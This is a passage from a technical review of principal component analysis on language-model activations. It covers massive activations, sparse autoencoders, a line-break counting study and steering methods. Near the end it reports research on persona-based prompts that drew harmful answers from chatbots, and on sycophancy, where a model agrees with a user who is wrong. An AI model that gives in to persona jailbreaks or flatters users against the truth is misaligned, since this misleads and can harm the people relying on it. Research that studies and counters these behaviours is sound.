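| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Counts of unusually long vectors suggest why. In GPT-2 they make up 1.4% of tokens, close to the 1.3% of tokens that come first in texts of this length. They make up 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so many must occur at later positions. The two rows for Llama-3.1-8B differ only in whether the text begins with the special start token. Without it, massive activations apparently also form at later positions, and dropping the first position has little effect.

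Filtering vectors by length works wherever the long ones occur. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, removing every vector more than five times as long as the median took out 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking, because in a later layer a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but 20 times removed no vectors.

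These shares also depend on text length. Most of Delisle and Tan's texts were short, averaging under 80 tokens in the test with different tokens removed, so first positions were common. For Pythia-160M, the share fell from 88% with texts of up to 128 tokens to 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which used other samples, reports that the largest single coordinate held only about 9% of the variance on average, and at most 17% in any model.

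### High variance but little information

The first component in large transformers has very little to do with the content of the text, whereas in Lampinen's networks it corresponded to one of the two questions. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on average activations to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of short texts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the classifiers' accuracy was 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% without the first component, and 38.7% with the first component alone, which is not far above guessing.

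The model fails without the first component. Delisle and Tan replaced every vector's score on that component with the average score and measured how well the model predicted text. The table gives their results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the same position | Random direction averaged |
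|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 4,642 | 85 | 13 |

The third column of numbers explains the second. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the component can be the same in every text as long as the first position keeps its usual large value. The component is needed for the model to work, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found for the massive activations themselves, but it holds no information about the particular text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position's average reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, which is consistent with the model having massive activations at positions that vary from text to text.

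Ablation alone therefore cannot show whether a component carries information about the text. Testing this requires replacing the component's value with its value from another text, or with an average that preserves whatever is constant.

A direction's variance may be a poor guide to its effect on the predicted token, even beyond the first component. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the main axes of variance and the direction along which the activations affect the predicted token. The two were nearly perpendicular on average across several instruction-tuned models. At the final layer, the angle was still 73 to 82 degrees, depending on the prompts.

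### How a score of 99.96% can hide a large error

A dominant component also distorts any score based on explained variance. Let w be the first component's share of the variance. For any method that rebuilds the activations, the unexplained fraction of the variance splits into two parts:

F(total) = w F(first) + (1 − w) F(rest)

F(first) is the fraction missed along the first component and F(rest) the fraction missed in all other directions. Because the first component is so large, methods that minimise squared error rebuild it almost perfectly, and F(first) is close to zero. Then

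F(rest) ≈ F(total) / (1 − w)

The reported error is therefore too small, as a measure of error outside the first component, by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). This factor is 2 for w = 0.5 and 33 for w = 0.97.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in this model, but the unexplained 0.037%, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside the first component. Across the nine models in which they measured both errors, the formula was accurate to within 0.2%.

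PCA has the same problem. Delisle and Tan found that the 64 components after the first missed 59% of the variance the first left unexplained in Qwen-2.5-7B. By the formula, a summary with all 65 components would still score about 99.9%.

This affects some published SAEs more than others. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the total error, compared with only 1.02 to 1.05 times in three other sets. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, one of those three sets, rescale each vector before reconstructing it.

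### Setting the first component aside

Delisle and Tan came to the first component through a puzzle about SAEs, which are PCA's main rivals for finding directions in large models. They trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. One would expect the features that matter most to the model to turn up every time. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. (They measured importance by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed the feature, and counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7.)

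This happens because an SAE can rebuild one strong direction in many ways. Suppose that the first component points along (1, 0). The SAE could use a single feature in that direction, or two features, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), whose sideways parts cancel so that they sum to (1, 0). With thousands of dimensions, the sideways parts can point in many directions, and every training run ends up with a different choice. Removing one of the two features leaves the other's sideways part uncanceled, an error of 0.87, so both look extremely important. In four of the models, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

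Delisle and Tan let their SAEs use 64 features at a time, with no penalty on the size of the features' activations. When they added such a penalty, which is lowest when the SAE uses a single aligned feature, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. This is good evidence for the explanation.

Their main remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract each vector's first component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the rebuilt vector to the model. The model therefore keeps the signal it needs for its attention sinks. In the models with the problem, the proportion of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the first component fell by 34%, and the harm from substituting the rebuilt activations for the originals fell by 44%.

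Accuracy improved much less in the other models, where errors fell by between 0.8% and 4.9%. A standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 features on the first component when a token has a massive activation, but such tokens are rare. Bypass also did little to increase the proportion of all features that recurred, which stayed between 44% and 68%. Language models' descriptions of the top features became less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, although they improved in five other models.

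Delisle and Tan tested the practical difference on subject–verb agreement. They chose five features from each top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, features from the standard top 50 never switched the verb, while features found with bypass switched it in 37.5% of cases. With an existing SAE, leaving features aligned with the first component out of the ranking was enough to switch it in 31.9% of cases.

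### A procedure with checks

The following steps adapt the procedure from the first section to a large model.

1. Record the length of the texts, whether the software adds a start token, the layer, and whether the vectors come from before or after rescaling. Collect several times as many vectors as there are dimensions.
2. Compute the length of every vector before running PCA. List the tokens and positions where it exceeds five times the median, and look for a gap between these and the rest.
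3. Run PCA on all the vectors in double precision. If the first component has nearly all its weight on a few coordinates, and only the long vectors have extreme scores on it, it reflects massive activations.
4. Remove the long vectors, recompute the mean and run PCA again. Recomputing matters because the old mean includes the outliers. Report the first component's share with and without them.
5. If the analysis has to include every token, set the first component aside instead and give later components' variance as a share of the remainder. In the five-vector example this would be a bad choice, since it removes unit 2 along with the outlier. In a space with thousands of dimensions, losing one direction costs little, as the classifiers showed.
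6. Check whether the result survives a different treatment of the outliers. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, offer the option of scaling every vector to length 1. In the five-vector example, this brings the first component to within about 9 degrees of the part-of-speech direction, with 76% of the variance.
7. Run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, and on texts that played no part in choosing which components to plot.
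8. Before calling a component important, replace its scores with the average for each position and with scores from other texts, and do the same for random directions.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation for cosine similarity, but this is less reliable in step 6. The division suits coordinates that are large at every token. When a coordinate is huge at only a few tokens, those tokens determine its standard deviation. In the five-vector example, the standard deviation of unit 2 is 40, so after division the four words differ by at most 0.15 on unit 2 and by 3 on unit 1.

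The choice of treatment can reverse the sign of a result. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares the layers of recent models and measures how far each model lies from a reference value. Gemma-3-12B, whose first vector was 11 times the usual length at one layer, was 17% below the reference value with all tokens included and 27% to 42% above it under the controls.

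## Large transformers: comparing activations from one position to the next

In Elman's networks, each activation vector depended on the one before it. In a transformer, the vector at position *t* in one layer depends on the vectors at positions 1 to *t* in the layer below, but not on the previous vector in its own layer.

One position's vector therefore need not carry the whole history, because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions. A path drawn through one layer from word to word also does not show successive steps of a computation, because each point is not computed from the point before it. Researchers still compare positions in transformers, by averaging vectors that share a label, as Elman did, or by measuring the shape of the path.

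### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of this type is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models, predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The prediction requires three quantities: the number of characters in the line so far, the usual line width, and the length of the next word. None of them is in the input, which consists of token numbers with no information about spelling. In the study's main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", takes up ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break.

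Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. They then did the following:

1. Record the residual stream at layer 2 for every token.
2. Label each token with the number of characters since the last line break, including its own.
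3. Average all the vectors with the same count, which gives 150 averages.
4. Run a PCA on the averages.

The first six components explained 95% of the variance. On components 1 to 3, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, with the counts in order along it. On components 4 to 6, the twist is more complex. The "manifold" in the title refers to such a curve. Because the count is a single number, the averages could have lain along a straight line instead. A linear readout predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but a readout can also work well on a curve, so this does not show that the averages lie on a line.

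Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the curve bends because a curve winding through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line can. The model rescales each vector before using it, which removes most differences in length, so the counts must be told apart mainly by direction. The directions of points on a straight line all fall within half a turn, which leaves little space between neighbours when there are 150 counts.

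Five attention heads in the first layer compute most of the character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last line break, then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to an estimate of the number of tokens since the break, multiplied by about four characters per token and corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and these lines point in different directions, so the curve appears only in the sum of the outputs. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

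A simple recurrent network would have to keep a running total and add each word's length to it. Haiku instead re-estimates the count at every token by attending back to the previous line break.

### Comparing the count with the width

Line-break tokens have their own curve, which represents the width of the line they end. An attention head can compare the count with the width through the dot product of its query (from the current token) and its key (from the line break). If both quantities were stored along a single straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, which grows with either quantity and has no peak where the two nearly match.

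Points on a circle work better. Suppose that each additional character turns the vector by 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the head's weights turn every count by a further 16 degrees, 42 lines up with 50 and their dot product is 1, the maximum. The same weights work for other widths, since a count of 72 lines up with a width of 80. But the peak is broad, and a count of 20 still has a dot product of cos 44° = 0.72 with a width of 50.

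A second circle that turns five times as fast sharpens the peak. At a count of 20, this circle contributes cos 220° = −0.77, and the average of the two is about −0.02. But at a count of 6, which is 36 characters short of the peak, the fast circle has made a full turn, so the average rises again to 0.65.

Haiku's activations have both features. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random control head from the same layer did not do this. As counts get farther apart, their similarity falls below zero and then partly recovers, a pattern known as ringing.

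A single boundary head would not fully distinguish how many characters are left in the line, since one of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 left. Three heads in the same layer respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary gave true line breaks a higher score than other tokens 91% of the time.

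### Changing the count

Much of this evidence comes from averages, which are open to the kind of objection that Tony Plate raised about Elman's averages. In the prepared texts, a count of 120 occurs only where lines are at least 120 characters wide, so the averages for high counts also reflect wide lines and fewer breaks. For this reason, even an untrained model's averages might change with the count. Gurnee and colleagues do not report testing an untrained model, but they did intervene on the model while it was running.

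One experiment removed the leading components of the averages from an early layer and, as a baseline, the same number of random directions. Removing the leading components did substantial harm only where the next token was a line break.

Another experiment changed the count itself. At the end of the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one:

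new vector = old vector − average for 42 + average for *c*

They did this in three early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing the vector only within the six-component space was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is much stronger evidence than the ablation because it keeps the directions and changes only the position along the curve. Editing the number of characters left also produced the expected changes.

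Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a passage in files that list changes to computer code. If the account is right, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example should draw their attention away from the line break. It did, and this disrupted a prediction that had a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly strings found in code, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

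Gurnee and colleagues used PCA only late in this study. They first tried to find the mechanism with linear readouts and interventions, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line's width. A relative of the sparse autoencoder, with ten million features, helped more. Ten of its features were active over overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65, which suggested a continuous curve. The researchers then knew to average the activations by the count.

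It is less clear how far the details extend to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the work and found SAE features that also activate most strongly at particular positions in the line. Automatic descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. A model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks.

### Separating position from content

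Averaging by one label leaves everything else in the vectors unexplained. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, divided each vector by two labels at once: its position in the text, counted in tokens, and the text it comes from. For text *c* and position *t*, they write

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

- μ is the average of all the vectors.
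- pos(t) is the average over all texts at position *t*, minus μ.
- ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text *c*, minus μ.
- resid(c, t) is whatever remains.

Suppose a unit has the values 5 and 7 at the two positions of one text, and 9 and 15 in another. The overall average is 9. The position parts are −2 and 2, and the text parts are −3 and 3. For the first value, 5, the average and the two parts add up to 9 − 2 − 3 = 4, so the remainder is 1. Statisticians split values the same way in the analysis of variance.

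Song and Zhong applied it to several models, using 6,400 passages. The table gives averages over layers for one collection of web text.

| Model | Estimated dimensions of the position part | Relative size of the position part | Cosine between texts, different topics | Cosine between texts, same topic | Cosine between position and text parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
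| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

("Relative size" compares the largest singular value of the position parts with that of the centred vectors.)

The position parts form a smooth curve, often a spiral, in about ten dimensions. The text parts cluster by topic and are nearly perpendicular to the position parts. A later layer can therefore use a token's position or its topic without much interference from the other. A plot of GPT-2's raw activations might mostly show position, and subtracting pos(t) before plotting would remove it.

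The pattern is weaker in Llama 2. On Wikipedia text, the average cosine between its position and text parts was 0.32, and texts on different topics were almost as similar (0.47) as texts on the same topic (0.60). Llama 2's position part is small, likely in part because the model uses position only inside attention, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input. In a model with massive activations, the first position's average could dominate the position parts.

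The curve does not depend on what the text says. When Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens, the position parts still occupied about ten dimensions, and slow waves accounted for 96% of the pattern of similarities among them. Training does affect the curve, since small transformers trained to add numbers did not always produce a smooth one.

### Do sentence paths become straighter?

A different approach ignores labels and measures the path itself. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, borrowed an idea from research on vision. If a network turns its input into a path that is nearly straight, it can predict the next state by continuing in the same direction. They take the step from each token's vector to the next, v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k), and define curvature as the angle between successive steps:

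curvature(k) = arccos( v(k+1) · v(k) / (|v(k+1)| |v(k)|) )

An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, 90 degrees means it makes a right-angled turn, and 180 degrees means it reverses direction.

They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Average curvature fell by around 10 degrees from the early layers to the middle ones, and often rose again towards the output. A copy with random weights had no such drop. The drop was bigger in larger GPT-2 models. In small models they trained themselves, the drop was minimal after training on a million words and grew with more data, levelling off at 100 million.

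Two further experiments linked curvature to prediction. In the first, sentences that were harder to predict, as measured by counts of three-word sequences, had somewhat higher curvature in the middle layers of the trained model. In the second, Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven, choosing the most likely token each time. The model's continuations had lower curvature than the human ones. They regard this as perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis, but such text is also more predictable, so the second experiment may add little to the first.

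"Straighter" here does not mean straight. The sentence averages in their plots lie roughly between 100 and 130 degrees, so a typical step partly reverses the one before. Points placed at random, with no connection between neighbours, would give about 120 degrees. Suppose now that each vector keeps a share *r* of the previous one and adds a fresh random part that keeps the typical length the same. In a space with many dimensions, the angle θ between successive steps then satisfies

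cos θ ≈ −(1 − r)/2

The angle is 120 degrees when *r* = 0 and about 110 when *r* = 0.3, and it falls towards 90 as *r* approaches 1. A drop of 10 degrees could therefore occur because neighbouring vectors have more in common, even if the path has no tendency to keep its direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko mention a similar possibility, that prediction favours slowly changing information about the context, and say their results cannot exclude it.

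Continuing in a straight line would also work poorly at such angles. If the steps are equally long, it is more accurate than assuming the vector stays the same only when the angle between steps is below 60 degrees. The model might still extrapolate along a few directions without this being visible in the overall angle, since most of each step may reflect the particular word.

Later studies examined when the straightening occurs. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found straightening in layers 15 to 25 of Gemma-2-27B, and less of it when they shuffled the tokens of each text. They also gave the model sequences of words from random walks on a hidden 6-by-6 grid, with an ordinary word at each point. Given a longer walk, the model got better at predicting which words were neighbours, and the paths of its activations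 through new test sequences became straighter.

The results were different when the model answered questions, such as naming a country's capital, after seeing examples. As the number of examples grew, the path became straighter over the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. In a test with riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that straightening accompanies continuous prediction and is not a general sign that a model is learning from its context.

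King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested the link between curvature and prediction. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Curvature over the preceding tokens had a correlation with entropy of at most about 0.15, so it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. They then shifted one token's vector in 300 random directions, each time by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector, and checked whether shifts that bent the path more also raised the entropy.

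The relationship between curvature and entropy depended on the direction of the shifts. When the shifts lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, more curvature reliably came with more entropy. There was no such reliable relationship for shifts in arbitrary directions or along the top principal components of the activations. The PCA result should be treated with some caution, because massive activations can take up the first component in GPT-2 models. Curvature also may not be what changes the entropy, since a shift along the latest step adds or removes some of the previous token's vector, which could affect the prediction by itself.

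King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. The models' predictions became slightly more certain but no worse on the validation text. A reward for curvature had the opposite effect in two of three data sets.

Other work casts doubt on extrapolation as the mechanism. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds that direction almost never persists from one word to the next at the layer it uses for prediction, and describes each word as effectively a fresh computation. One would expect this from the design of a transformer. The recent path still helps predict how much effort people need to process a word. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence, so an average over whole sentences can hide considerable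 variation.

### Waves from smooth drift alone

PCA tends to produce smooth curves and spirals from any path that changes gradually. The standard reference in neuroscience is Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which shows that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, produce wave-like components even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that very different data sets can have similar components, so the components are weak evidence of where the data came from.

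*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for shifted signals. Suppose that every unit has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but unit *i* has it slightly early or late, by τᵢ. For small shifts,

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the curve. The slope of a bell goes up and then down, like one cycle of a wave. PCA will therefore find a bell and a wave, although there is only one signal.

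Smooth drift has the same effect without any signal at all. In a random walk, each point is the previous one plus a step in a fresh random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the PCA of such walks in 2018, after researchers had seen unexplained loops in plots of networks' weights during training. For a long walk of T steps in a space with many dimensions, the score on component *k* follows the wave cos(πkt/T), and the component's share of the variance is

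6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two form an arch when plotted against each other, and the third adds a twist. *The purposeful drunkard* points out that paths from layer to layer can also show this pattern, because each layer adds to the residual stream.

The problem arises when one computes the components from the path itself. Elman's plots are less prone to it because he computed his components from the whole training set.

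Song and Zhong prove that smoothness fully explains the spiral in their position parts. If the similarity between two positions changes smoothly with each position, a few low-frequency waves can closely reproduce all the similarities. The spiral is therefore evidence only that the model represents nearby positions similarly.

The line-break study is harder to judge. By the formula above, the first six components of a random walk explain about 91% of its variance, close to the 95% for Haiku's averages. So neither the twisting curve nor the small number of components would distinguish the model's count from a random walk. Gurnee and colleagues also report that simple waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Their derivation of the ripples closely resembles the way the artefact arises. It starts with points that resemble only their neighbours and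 fits them into a few dimensions.

The ringing is better evidence, because it appears in the cosines between the average vectors, before any projection onto components. In Haiku, the vectors for counts that are far apart become more similar again, whereas in a random walk the expected distance between two points keeps growing with the number of steps between them. This suggests that the model packs the counts into a small space, and that PCA did not create the ripples by leaving dimensions out.

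The interventions show that the model uses the position along the curve, because moving the vector along it changes the line breaks. The boundary heads also turn the curve by the right amount, which would be unexpected if the drift had no role in the computation. It is still unclear whether the model needs the ripples, because Gurnee and colleagues replaced either the whole averages or all six components together. One could test this by substituting averages from a smoother curve, with components 4 to 6 held constant, and checking whether the model still breaks lines in the right places.

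## Steering, detection and localisation: principal components against other methods

Researchers can test a single principal component by intervention, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Haiku's whole curve. Let h be an activation vector and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h + αv

Ablation removes the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h · v) v

The model then continues from the altered vector, and the researcher checks how its output changes.

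In the four-word example from the first section, the component for grammatical number is (1, −1)/√2, and the plural noun is at (1, 3). Steering it with α = 2.83 moves it to (3, 1), where the singular noun is. Ablation moves both nouns to (2, 2), so later layers receive the same values for both. Ablation tests whether the output depends on a direction, while steering also tests whether moving one way along it has the expected effect. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, researchers have to look at examples or try both signs to find out which effect each one has.

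Ablation, or steering with a large α, can produce a vector that never occurs in the model's normal use. If we add 5 to every activation in the example, the nouns score 9.90 on the part-of-speech component and the verbs 4.24. Ablation sets both scores to 0, which is further from the average than any word's score, and the model might fail for that reason alone. Replacing each score with the average, 7.07, avoids this.

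### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots answer as a helpful assistant by default, but they can play other roles, such as a pirate or a lawyer, on request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent such roles. They had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role, which gave 1,200 responses for each role. Another language model judged whether each response was fully or only partly in character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all response tokens, separately for the fully and partly in-character responses. This left between 377 and 463 averages per model for the PCA.

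Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component had characters like bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It ordered the roles similarly in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Later components agreed less well across models. The third components of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.56 with each other and almost none with Gemma's.

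Lu and colleagues suspected that the first component tracks how close a role is to the default assistant. They had computed the components from the role-playing responses, so they could test this by projecting the default responses onto them. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

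It is still unclear what the component measures. A bard and a consultant use different words, so their average activations over all response tokens would differ even in a model with random weights. Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, and took this as a sign that the distinction comes from the original training text. But they ran the base model on responses written by the finished model, so the similarity may partly come from the shared text.

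Steering is better evidence. The researchers steered with the average default activation minus the average activation for fully in-character roles, a direction they named the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71, an angle of less than about 45 degrees. The two directions are therefore very close for a space with thousands of dimensions, but not identical. When the researchers repeated the interventions with the first component, they found the axis equally effective.

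In one test, the models played 50 roles close to the assistant's end of the axis, such as a debugger or an economist, and answered questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, they usually took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. When steered away from the assistant, they increasingly claimed to be someone else. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

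A second test used 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Between 65% and 89% of them succeeded on the unsteered models, and steering towards the assistant reduced this significantly. The steered models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

Constant steering also alters responses that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a version that acts only when the score falls below a threshold τ:

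h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2, this raises a score of 0.5 to 2 and leaves a score of 3 unchanged. Applying it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The layers and threshold were chosen by comparing settings on these same tests, so the figure may be a little too high.

They also plotted how the score on the axis changes over a conversation, and the plots resemble Elman's trajectories on a larger scale. The scores stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Earlier drift had little effect of its own. The content of the latest user message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted how far it would move from the previous one (R²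 = 0.10).

A low score doesn't mean that the model will behave badly. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant on this component, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon.

### Scaling a subspace to control sycophancy

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) intervened on many components at once. They wanted a single setting that could smoothly increase or decrease sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

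Chen and colleagues built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. In every prompt the user suggests a wrong answer, and the text ends with "Answer: (A)". Option A is the user's suggestion in one prompt of each pair, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when nobody states an opinion. They subtracted one prompt's activation vector from the other's, centred the 200 differences and ran PCA on them, keeping 100 components for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 150 for Gemma-2-9B.

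Centring removes the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts, which is the direction that simpler steering methods use. The components therefore describe how the pairs differ from one another. Some of that variation probably comes from what the answers are about, since each pair puts different answer texts in position A.

To intervene, they split each activation vector into the part inside the subspace of these components and the part outside it:

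new vector = μ + β² (part inside) + β (part outside)

Here μ is the average difference, subtracted from the vector before the split. At β = 1 nothing changes, and at β = 1.8 the part inside grows by a factor of 3.24 and the rest by 1.8. Steering pushes every vector the same way, whereas a larger β makes a vector's negative score on a component more negative. Chen and colleagues say they established by experiment that a larger β means more honesty, which doesn't follow from the formula.

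Changing β controlled honesty well across three models and three data sets. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that honesty rose at every step. The largest shifts averaged 15.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 8.7 for four other methods. Adding a multiple of the average difference gave larger shifts than that in some directions, but the correlation was close to zero (−0.12), so a larger multiple often had the opposite effect to a smaller one. The control also seemed to extend to free-form answers, though each test had only 30 examples.

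It is less clear that the result depends on using principal components. Changing the exponent on the inside part from 2 to 1.5 reduced the correlation to 0.32, and changing it to 2.5 reduced it to 0.14. Using a different number of components gave a correlation of 0.09. The checks varied the layer, the number of components, the exponents and the parts of the vector that the method kept, but none replaced the components with the same number of random directions, which would have been the most informative comparison.

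Chen and colleagues also examined what the first ten components represent by multiplying each one by the weight matrix that converts the model's last activation vector into token scores, then listing the highest-scoring tokens. At one end, these tended to be words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". At the other, they were words of agreement ("indeed", "truly", "sure") mixed with code fragments such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", which have no obvious connection with sycophancy. They conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as the signal they wanted, and suggest that this is why the method also needs the part outside the subspace.

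Some of this mixing is expected because PCA's components must be perpendicular, even if the model's own directions are not. But any direction, even a random one, has some highest-scoring tokens, so a list like this also needs comparing with lists for random directions.

### More features than dimensions

If superposition occurs, some principal components must mix features, because a layer with *d* units has at most *d* components, too few for each feature to have its own.

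Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature a is active, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with a and −0.5 with b and c. A later unit that ignores negative values can therefore read each feature without interference from the others. If a and b are active together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies the right two. If all three are active, they cancel and the activation vector is zero. The scheme works only when few features are active at a time.

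PCA fails on this layer. If each feature is active on its own a third of the time, the variance is 0.5 in every direction, so PCA returns two arbitrary perpendicular axes, as it does for the Ferris wheel. Nothing in the result shows that there are three features.

Larger spaces have room for far more nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A standard probability bound guarantees that at least 20,000 directions fit in this space with every pairwise cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Any two features stored along such directions interfere only slightly, and a model can tolerate this interference as long as most features are off most of the time.

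### Sparse autoencoders and independent components

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop the limit of *d* directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two halves of an SAE as

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

where x is the activation vector and z is a much longer list of feature activations. In the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, under the name Gemma Scope, σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

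|x − x̂|² + λ (number of active features)

The second term favours solutions that reconstruct each vector from few features. For the three-feature layer, an SAE with three features could reconstruct each vector using one active feature. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active on a typical token.

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But training them takes a lot of compute. Liu and Han (2026) note in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope consists of hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that the project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

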